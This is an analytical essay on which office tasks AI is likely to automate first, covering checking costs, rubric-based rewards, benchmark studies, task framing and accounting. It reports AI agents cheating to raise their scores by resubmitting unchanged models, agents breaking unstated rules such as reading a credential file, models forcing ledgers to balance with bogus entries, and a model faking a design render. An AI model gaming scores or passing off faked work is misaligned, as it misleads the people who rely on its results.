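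Better AI can make this worse. Suppose the effort is worth only 1 point to a second worker. While the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand, because delegating would lose them 1.4 points to save 1. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses them only 0.7 points, so they switch. The employer now loses 1.3 points and gets back 0.3, so the improvement has left it 1 point worse off. The loss would disappear if the AI became as good as the worker.

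The workers in the model know how good the AI is and do what is best for them, so none of this requires laziness or misplaced trust in AI. Those who are good at spotting mistakes become more valuable to the employer, including some who were slow at doing the task themselves. A small difference in checking skill can also abruptly shift behaviour from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

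Huang and colleagues didn't test these predictions on workers, but they showed how an employer might estimate the model's quantities, using data on one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but it illustrates the kind of trade that worries them, in which the lost accuracy is less obvious than the time saved.

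If an employer can see whether workers check, it could pay them directly for checking, and in the model this leads more of them to check. That payment is another cost of using AI, and the $10 cost of checking in the earlier example doesn't include it.

### Using AI to check AI

A firm could avoid the problem by having another AI do the checking. Suppose that, in the example with $5,000 mistakes, the AI checker costs $1 and catches 90% of the mistakes. The total cost is then $2 + $1 + $25 = $28, which is lower than under any arrangement with a human checker.

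Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar systems may have the same blind spots. If one model misreads an ambiguous clause, another trained on the same data may well misread it the same way. If the checker catches 90% of human mistakes but only half of the first AI's, 2.5% of the work goes out wrong and the total cost is $128. A firm that tested the checker only on past human mistakes would expect to pay $28 and wrongly replace the $60 worker.

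The size of this effect still has to be measured. Catalini and colleagues include a penalty for shared mistakes in their model and assume it is large, but they don't measure it. The effect should depend on the kind of check. For example, the program that checked the invoices is ordinary code, so it won't share a language model's misreadings.

### When firms don't check at all

High checking costs keep people in their jobs only if firms refuse to use AI output that no one has checked. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use it anyway, because other people will bear part of the damage.

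Suppose a mistake does $5,000 of damage, but the firm pays only $500 of it and its customers bear the rest. Unchecked AI then costs the firm $2 + 0.05 × $500 = $27. Adding the $40 check would raise this to $44.50, and the person still costs $60, so the firm uses AI without checking it, although the total cost to the firm and its customers is $252. If a court or regulator made the firm pay the whole $5,000, the person would be the cheapest option again.

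In this model, AI does every task it can do more cheaply than a worker, and checking costs determine only whether the results are trustworthy. AI takes over tasks in the runaway zone as early as those in the safe zone, so checking costs alone don't predict which tasks it takes over first. They delay automation only where the firm pays for its own mistakes, through legal liability, lost customers or insurance premiums.

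Some firms seem to hold back from AI because of its risks. In an August 2026 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, firms without AI cited cost less often than any other reason for not adopting it. More than a third worried about privacy, security or confidentiality, and a similar share worried about accuracy or reliability. This counts against a narrow version of the view, in which the price of the AI decides what firms automate. It fits the broader version, in which firms also consider the cost of mistakes and leaks, although the survey covered why firms don't use AI at all, not which tasks they would give it first.

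## Can AI learn work that has no answer key?

Little office work has an answer key. Nobody can look up the correct summary of a contract, the correct reply to an angry customer or the correct advice to a board. The verifiability view is broadly right about the order of automation if AI learns such work much more slowly than it learns programming, or never learns it well. But if AI learns both about equally fast, verifiability matters much less than Karpathy and Wei suppose.

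Developers have two main ways to work around a missing answer key. They can list what a good answer contains and have another model grade each attempt against that list. They can also train the model on work that does have an answer key, such as mathematics, and hope the skill carries over.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading work that has no single right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key in reinforcement learning with rubrics. Each criterion has a weight, and an attempt earns the weight of every criterion it meets.

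Take the manager who wants a 300-word summary of a 40-page supply contract. A lawyer might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that the buyer must pay for a minimum quantity each year | 4 |
| Says that the price can rise every January | 3 |
| Gives the correct notice period for ending the contract | 3 |
| Has no more than 300 words | 1 |
| Uses the company's five headings | 1 |

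Suppose a model writes four summaries, which earn 9, 7, 5 and 2 of the 12 points, or 0.75, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.17 as fractions. The first two score above the average of 0.48, so training favours them over the last two, as it did with the reconciliations. If only a perfect summary counted, all four would fail and the model would learn nothing. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, call rewards that give partial credit "dense" and a single pass-or-fail reward "sparse".

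Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer key is the simplest rubric, with one criterion that a program can check. Verifiable and unverifiable work therefore differ by degree. A program can check the summary's word count as easily as a sum, and the notice period almost as easily, but checking the warning about minimum quantities takes a reader who understands the sentence.

Rubrics can also improve training on work that already has an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes an experiment in which combining answer-key problems with rubric-graded open questions worked better than using either kind of reward alone. The survey also covers rubrics that lower the score for bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. In the bank reconciliation, a criterion requiring a document for every adjustment would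 catch the invented $350.

A model trained on the lawyer's rubric could learn to cram in every clause a lawyer might have listed, which would raise its score but make the summary worse.

The grader can also be unreliable. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions, with reviewers' soundness scores to test whether language models can spot an unsound plan before anyone spends money on it. *rTaste* (2026), a later benchmark of research judgement, summarises the finding as a strong bias towards approval. A model would learn little from a grader with that bias, just as it would from a task on which every attempt passes, because good and bad work would get similar scores.

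Checking whether a summary includes a notice period is much easier than judging a research plan. I expect rubrics to work best where an expert can break quality into small factual points, as they can for many routine reports and reviews. If the expert can only write "the argument is convincing", the grader still has to work out what makes an argument convincing.

### Skills that carry over

Skill carries over between similar checkable tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes training a model on some tasks in a category, such as algebra, and testing it on others in the same category. The gains ranged from 6.3% in arithmetic, where the model was already fairly good, to 11.7% in algebra. But one kind of algebra is much more like another than it is like work on a contract.

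*Breaking Barriers* (2025) gives a reason to expect less from the longer step. It labels each step in models' written reasoning by type and compares how often each type occurs in different fields. The measure of difference, the Jeffreys divergence, is zero if two fields use the same mix of steps and rises as the mixes diverge:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Different sets of mathematics problems (average) | 0.15 |
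| Mathematics and code | 0.18 |
| Mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks | 0.29 |
| Code and knowledge-intensive tasks | 0.69 |

Reasoning about code is almost as similar to reasoning about mathematics as the reasoning on two different sets of mathematics problems is to each other. Tasks that depend on knowledge of a field need a different mix of reasoning steps, especially compared with code. The paper reports that larger models transferred their gains to new fields no better than smaller ones did. However, its divergences measure how similar the reasoning is, not how much a model learns, and models have changed a lot since mid-2025.

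A more direct way to look for transfer is to check how AI's performance on ordinary office work changed while developers were training heavily on mathematics and code.

### Thousands of tasks, rated by people who do them

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has the broadest data on this question. The study started from the O\*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote realistic cases of each task, about 150 words long, with all the necessary information in the prompt. The results cover 12,078 cases of 6,648 tasks.

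Five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each case in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 on how a manager would see it, with 7 or more meaning usable without edits. These ratings are a more direct measure of automation than estimates of time saved, because an answer that needs no edits comes close to automating the task.

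Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of the answers were usable without edits. About half (49.7%) were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The results for some of the 22 fields were:

| Field | Usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
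| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |

Someone who believes in verifiability would expect computing to be near the top. It tied with finance and came below social work. Part of the explanation is that the computing tasks were longer, but length made surprisingly little difference. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all the data is

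log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

This is about 68% for a ten-minute task, 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. Based on the average times, task length could account for roughly five points of the eight-point gap between computing and office support, but less than two points of the six-point gap between computing and social work.

The raters may account for the rest. A programmer can often see that a faulty function won't run, while a social worker may be unable to tell whether a plausible support plan would fail. If mistakes are easier to spot in checkable work, that work will get lower ratings for the same quality, so I wouldn't read much into the ranking of fields. The legal figure is also less certain than the others because it rests on only 600 ratings.

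Change over time is better evidence, because strict raters are strict with old and new models alike. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most fields. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", in contrast to a "crashing wave" that suddenly takes over one group of tasks.

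During those months, reinforcement learning with answer keys became the standard way to improve models' reasoning. If it had helped only with checkable work, and nothing else had improved, models would not have improved in most fields. So either the skill transferred to open-ended work, or developers were making models better at that work in other ways, such as using rubrics and more examples to imitate. The MIT data can't separate these explanations, but both count against the idea that AI improves much more slowly at work without an answer key.

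In one sense, the lack of an answer key even makes work easier to automate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had earlier measured success on software and research tasks, most of which have definite right answers. Success on those tasks fell about four times as steeply with length as it did in the study by Mertens and colleagues, with a coefficient of −1.08 compared with −0.27. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may be an important reason for the difference. A report with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to send, whereas one bug can make a program useless.

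"Good enough to send" was judged only by reading the answers, though, and nobody acted on the advice to see whether it worked. The short format also makes AI look better at long tasks than it is, since a 700-word answer to a task that takes a person 20 hours is probably more like a plan than the finished work. Every prompt also included all the information needed, so the models never had to search a shared drive or ask a colleague what the client wanted.

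The models tested are also old by now. If success rates kept rising at the same pace, the leading models would complete about 78% of the 90-minute tasks by the end of 2026. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% for most tasks by 2030, but they call this an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power to be hard to sustain.

Employers can be much harder to please than these raters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title scored highest on Epoch's general index of capabilities. The MIT results are good evidence that AI can produce acceptable text without an answer key, but they don't establish that it can match a demanding expert.

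### Doing research and judging it

Two August 2026 experiments on AI safety research address that question more directly. One gave AI a score to improve, and the other asked it for a judgement that no program can check.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

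Three to five tests measured each behaviour. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

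The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, for all ten behaviours, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

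The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a direct comparison. But when work can be scored, a machine has the advantage of being able to make 150 attempts, especially when it costs about $4 an hour and a researcher costs $150. The agents also sometimes cheated to raise their scores. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 broke the rules, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance.

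In a further experiment on grading by models, Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed tests with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent had about 60 hours to choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. Good behaviour in an open conversation has no answer key, but automatic audits guided the agent most of the way to the released version's score. The 65% may be a little high, because the agent was optimising for the same tool that produced the final score.

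In the other experiment, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks a model to read two proposals for AI safety research and pick the better one. It uses the opinions of experienced researchers in place of an answer key. The task's frame is complete, so the test isolates the effect of having no answer key unusually well.

Those opinions were at first too inconsistent to use. When researchers scored proposals separately, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Estimated agreement reached 77% on the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

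The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would do that well about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested a range of models, so the best score could be luck. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance, because a model as good as the researchers would almost never score so low on that many pairs.

General ability didn't seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

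Fable 5 had a specific weakness in comparing proposals that answered the same question. It got only about four of those 18 pairs right, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how directly a proposal answers its question, a fault that sounds fixable. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that people and models had too little to go on. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

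Other studies have found the same division between doing the work and choosing what to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently a model's own experiments reach an expert's score on a fixed research problem. The expert's score is the best of at least two human attempts per task, by people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses in which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline on this kind of skill. In their own test against the published work of a leading political scientist, the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

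*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but not the specific approaches. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that a model can fail to predict what researchers will do and still have good ideas. But in a blind comparison, experts judged the AI proposals that matched nothing in the literature to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers the models hadn't anticipated.

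Models can learn from millions of published papers, but there are very few records of an experienced researcher comparing two plans and saying which one to drop. This shortage of examples of research judgement could explain much of the problem. If so, a developer could pay for more.

### A barrier or a delay?

The MIT ratings and AI's record against professionals in GDPval are evidence that AI can do some work well even when nothing can score it objectively, so the strongest version of the verifiability view is wrong. A weaker version is still plausible, in which AI soon becomes adequate at work without an answer key but stops improving before it matches the best people.

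The results on TASTE are consistent with that kind of barrier, because models that lead on other tests did little better than chance. But 92 pairs are too few to distinguish slow progress from none. Reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% would take about 350 pairs, if the two models' errors were unrelated.

I think the lack of an answer key is more likely to delay AI's learning than to prevent it, because much of the work that seems impossible to check is only slow or expensive to check. Someone could settle a disagreement over two research proposals by carrying out both. That might take a year, which is too slow for scoring thousands of attempts, but each completed project adds to the evidence. Chen and colleagues expect a similar delay in their own field. Some failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, so they worry that safety research will improve more slowly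 than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

For office work, this would mean that the order of automation depends partly on how much it costs to score the work well. Lawyers can write rubrics for contract summaries at a modest cost, and a company with many contracts could spread that cost over all of them. Advice on whether to enter a new market is harder to score, because the outcome takes years to arrive, depends on much besides the advice, and happens only once. If there is a real barrier anywhere, it is probably in cases like this, where even the people involved never find out whether they were right.

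An experiment could separate the explanations. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) uses a suitable design, varying the types of prompt and reward while keeping the training recipe the same. A developer could use equal computing power to train one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, and another on contract summaries with rubrics. Lawyers who did not help write the rubrics would then compare both copies' summaries with an expert's, without knowing the source of each. They would repeat the comparison for each new generation of models.

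If the copy trained on mathematics and code improved about as much as the copy trained with rubrics, the missing answer key would hardly matter. If only the copy trained with rubrics kept improving, verifiability would affect the speed of automation, because rubrics cost money to write. I would be persuaded that there is a barrier if rubric scores kept rising from one generation to the next while the lawyers still preferred the expert's summary.

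## What happens when nobody has specified the task?

The MIT study and GDPval can't show whether AI depends on a frame, because almost all their tasks come with one. In a clean test, like the audit experiment proposed earlier, the same model would attempt a task with and without the goal, the scope or the standard, and people would attempt both versions too.

### Removing part of the instructions

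*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It has 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and writing a report from access logs, each written in seven versions. The full version gives the goal, the context (which files to use, how to submit the result) and the constraints (what the agent must not open or change). Each of the other six versions makes one of these ambiguous or leaves it out. For example, one task is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the instruction is to give a suitable summary of the file, and when the goal is left out, the instructions only identify the file.

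Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task and met all the original constraints, including any omitted from the instructions.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
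| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

These drops are very large, but the scoring accounts for a lot of them. An agent that receives a file and no request can't know that somebody wanted the number of lines, and neither could a person. The results show how much the missing information mattered, but they don't show that a person would have coped better without it, because no people attempted the incomplete versions.

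The last row is the most worrying for a firm. Agents finished the task as often as before, but every one that finished had broken a rule nobody had given it. A careful colleague might guess some of those rules. In the directory task, for example, an agent fails if it reads a prohibited credential file, even if it sets all the permissions correctly. An employee who came across a file of passwords would probably leave it alone without being told.

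### Asking instead of guessing

Most people who received a file and no request would ask what to do with it. The agents in AM-Bench sometimes asked, but nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with complete instructions. On that assumption, the success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing and from 19.4% to 29.1% when the context is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints are missing.

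Agents probably ask so rarely about constraints because they can finish the task without knowing them. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent asks the user a question after its first tool call fails for lack of information. That works for a missing file name, but when the user hasn't said that something is forbidden, the omission doesn't make anything fail, so the agent gets no signal that it should ask.

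How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. They asked in 27% of the runs with incomplete instructions in one harness, but in only 9% to 11% in the other three. A developer can therefore change how often an agent asks without waiting for a better model.

Better models alone may not help much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five when something was missing or ambiguous. Crediting them for their unanswered questions didn't change that order. But five models tested at a single point in time can't show a trend, and each run was limited to five minutes, which left little time to look for clues.

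*LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and lets the agent question a simulated user who can see the original instructions. This is more realistic than giving the agent no reply, but it is too generous in one way, because the simulated user always has complete instructions to consult. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 incomplete software requests, addresses this by requiring both that the answer to a good question would help and that a typical user would know it. A bank manager who wonders whether to trust the financial-crime metrics may not know what error rate to tolerate, in which case an agent that asks will learn only that nobody has decided.

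### A rewrite that nobody requested

Shipper gives a small, informal example of the same problem. Shipper built a document editor, Proof, by describing what it should do and letting AI write the code. The editor kept breaking, and a senior engineer eventually had to fix it. Every's Senior Engineer benchmark gives an agent the code from before the repair, along with a long, exasperated request for help.

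The request contains a lot of guidance, though it reads like an amateur's. It suggests rebuilding the program from first principles, points to the live collaboration feature as the likely source of trouble, and asks which conditions should hold throughout the new code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100 on its best run, about 30 points more than Claude Opus 4.7. Senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s. Shipper estimates that the score would have been close to zero if the request had been only to "solve all of the errors that keep popping up", because the model would have fixed the errors one at a time.

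The second number is a guess about one codebase, and much of the drop would come from the grading. The benchmark rewards a rewrite, so an agent that fixed every error as requested would still score badly. How an engineer would handle the narrower request matters more for the frame view. A good one might fix the urgent errors and then tell Shipper that they all come from the same design mistake. To test this, the benchmark would have to include engineers' responses to the narrow request and give credit for the warning.

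Some of the missing guidance is also easy to supply. A firm could add one line to every repair request, telling the agent to check whether the errors have a common cause before fixing any of them. Somebody has to think of that line, but only once, and it would work for other broken programs. It is much harder to write a standing instruction for deciding whether this editor is worth rebuilding, since that depends on how many people use it and what else the engineers could be doing.

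### What a client's brief leaves open

Most requests at work fall between a complete specification and a bare file name. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis, collected mostly from people who had done them for paying clients. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if most of the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

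The best agent in October 2025, Manus, managed this on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise between October and July came from a better setup, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

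A brief counts as a frame in most respects. The freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs. Mazeika and colleagues asked them about anything unclear or missing, and excluded any project that required talking to the client. The goal, scope and inputs were therefore settled before the agent started. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for large, "loosely defined" problems, but the model's score on the index is not evidence that it can handle them.

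The standard for finished work is less settled. One brief is for an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, in a flat two-dimensional style and set to a supplied voiceover. The advertisement should explain how the company works and build trust in the brand. An editor can check the video's length, but nobody has written down what would make it build trust. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead.

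The rise to 41.3% therefore shows that agents can increasingly meet standards that exist only as professional convention. This counts against a strong form of Shipper's view, that someone has to spell out what good work looks like. It is weaker evidence that agents can satisfy a particular client's preferences, because they have seen many advertisements but don't know what this tree surgeon disliked about the last one.

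The agents behind the 2.5% figure failed at things the client had explicitly asked for, so the figure is not good evidence that agents needed better frames. In about 400 early evaluations, 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One common failure was a video far shorter than the brief requested, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

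The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer. Longer projects contain more decisions, so agents should have failed at them more often if each unstated preference were another chance to go wrong. Either the briefs settled most of the decisions that mattered, or agents usually made acceptable choices about the rest. The mix of projects may also hide an effect of length, because some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, were too hard for the models for other reasons.

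It is still unclear how far people agree on the unwritten standard. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative now that agents succeed on two projects in five, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work becomes more complex.

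### Passing the tests and failing the review

Unwritten standards are easier to see in software, because automatic tests check the written ones. In August 2025, METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to merge. The code usually did what it should, but it lacked its own tests and documentation, or was so untidy that the next programmer would struggle with it. Maintainers expect tests, documentation and readable code even when a request doesn't mention them.

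That model is now old, but a more recent result suggests that automatic checks still miss a lot. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on earlier models, which had an overall success rate of about 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the AI judge |
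|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but the model had made it with an image generator, and the 3D design it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The judge would have had to open the design in the right software and look around to notice. No client would think to specify in a brief that the picture must show the actual design.

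The judge inflated the scores but put the models in nearly the right order. The order may matter more for training, since reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another. But ranking whole models is easier than ranking several attempts at the same bathroom, and a developer who trained on this judge's scores would reward faked pictures.

METR has also studied how much messy tasks hold AI back. In March 2025 it rated its test tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as having to search for information or not knowing exactly how the result will be scored. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as quickly on them as on the tidier ones. If that trend has continued, messiness delays AI but doesn't stop it. However, even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the tasks behind METR's chart of AI progress as well-defined,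 self-contained and easy to verify.

For its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also describes the added tasks. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

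This is probably the clearest recent failure on work with an unwritten standard. The researchers can recognise a useful evaluation but would struggle to list in advance what makes it useful, partly because that depends on which evaluations they already have. The failure would be easier to interpret with a human comparison, since experts may also reject most of their colleagues' ideas. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result is weaker evidence about frames because, as in TASTE, the task specified exactly what to read and what to produce.

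### Faster progress on specified tasks

Progress on well-specified work appears to be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They attribute most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with the research.

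The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

The estimate is consistent with two opposite trends on vague tasks. If skill at specified work carries over, AI should also be getting better at vague tasks faster than before. If it doesn't, the difference that AM-Bench measured will grow as AI improves at specified work. METR considers the link between its benchmark scores and broader ability uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most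 important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers at Anthropic did describe "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could. Much of that work is deciding what to try next, so if AI began making such contributions by itself, that would be good evidence that skill at specified work carries over.

### Giving the agent a client

When the missing information exists somewhere, the lack of a defined frame looks more like a shrinking problem than a lasting limit. An agent can infer a professional convention from thousands of examples, find a company's habits in last month's files, or ask the person who made the request. Agents have become much better at inferring conventions, as the freelance projects show, and changing the harness can nearly triple how often they ask questions. It is much less clear whether they can help a client who hasn't yet worked out what they want, because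 almost every experiment starts with complete instructions and then hides some of them from the agent.

The projects that require talking to the client, which Mazeika and colleagues excluded, would make a better test. Researchers could recruit clients with a real need and record the first message each sends. Some freelancers and agents would start from that message and could question the client. Others would start from a finished brief, written after the client had talked the project through with a professional. The clients would then decide which work to accept without knowing who produced it.

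The measure to watch is the success rate without a brief divided by the success rate with one. In AM-Bench, this ratio was 16% for agents that had no goal (12.5 / 76.5), or 48% on the assumption that someone had answered their questions. Suppose clients accept 90% of freelancers' work with a finished brief and 72% without one, a ratio of 80%, but accept only 40% and 12% of agents' work, a ratio of 30%. If the next generation of agents manages 60% and 45%, its ratio is 75%, and the gap with freelancers has nearly closed. If it manages 60% and 18%, it is better at both kinds of work but its ratio is still 30%, and Shipper's view has passed a serious test.

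The researchers would also have to record how much of the client's time each project took. An agent could match the freelancers by asking the client 60 questions, but the client would then be writing the brief one answer at a time and would still be doing the framing.

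## Accounting and finance

Much accounting work has a defined frame. Companies must record their transactions, close their books monthly and file tax returns annually, and laws and accounting standards specify most of what these records must contain. Finance uses the same figures to answer more open questions, such as what a company is worth. The two fields therefore include some work that AI would take over early under every view, and some for which the views give different predictions. The table shows what each view implies for typical cases.

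| Work | Rules | Verifiability | Frame | Cost and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and matching transactions | Early | Early | Early | Early |
| Monthly close | Early, except estimates | Early, with past closes to compare | Early | Later, because mistakes carry forward |
| Tax return | Early | Early for sums, late for contested positions | Early, once somebody has the facts | Later, because of penalties |
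| Audit judgement | Late | Late | Late | Late |
| Valuation | Early for the formula, late for the inputs | Late | Early, if somebody fixes the assumptions | Depends on who relies on it |
| Investment decisions | Late | Early for rapid trading, late for long holdings | Late | Early for small sums |

### From single transactions to the monthly close

Coding a transaction means assigning it to an account, such as travel or rent. Ordinary software can code a repeat payment to the landlord, but a $480 hotel bill might be travel, staff training or a client dinner. Digits, which sells accounting software, says that leading language models now code transactions as accurately as people do. Language models are less suited to calculating totals. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that most accounting needs certainty, and that people often use language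 models as calculators because their records are still in manual spreadsheets.

The monthly close combines many of these small tasks. The accountant codes the month's transactions, reconciles the bank account, records costs that suppliers have not billed yet, and checks the balance of every account. In the summer of 2025, the start-up Penrose tested leading models on this work with AccountingBench (described in Lee's *AI In Accounting* and Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*). The models had to close a real company's books month after month, using a year of its financial records. The best ones started close to an accountant's figures but drifted further off as mistakes accumulated. When an account did not match the bank's records, models sometimes forced it to balance with transactions that did not belong there.

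A ledger can become less accurate over a year even if the AI model keeping it makes the same mistake every month, because uncorrected errors add up. Suppose customers owe a company $160,000, and each month the model records $2,000 of their payments as new sales instead of marking the old invoices as paid. The ledger overstates what customers owe by $2,000, or 1.25%, after one month and by $24,000, or 15%, after 12 months.

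A ledger can balance even when an entry is wrong. Accountants record every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. When a customer pays a $2,000 invoice, the correct entry debits cash and credits unpaid invoices. If the entry credits sales instead, debits still equal credits and the cash still agrees with the bank, but the invoice still appears unpaid. An accountant would find the mistake by checking the list of overdue invoices and asking why reliable customers seemed to have stopped paying.

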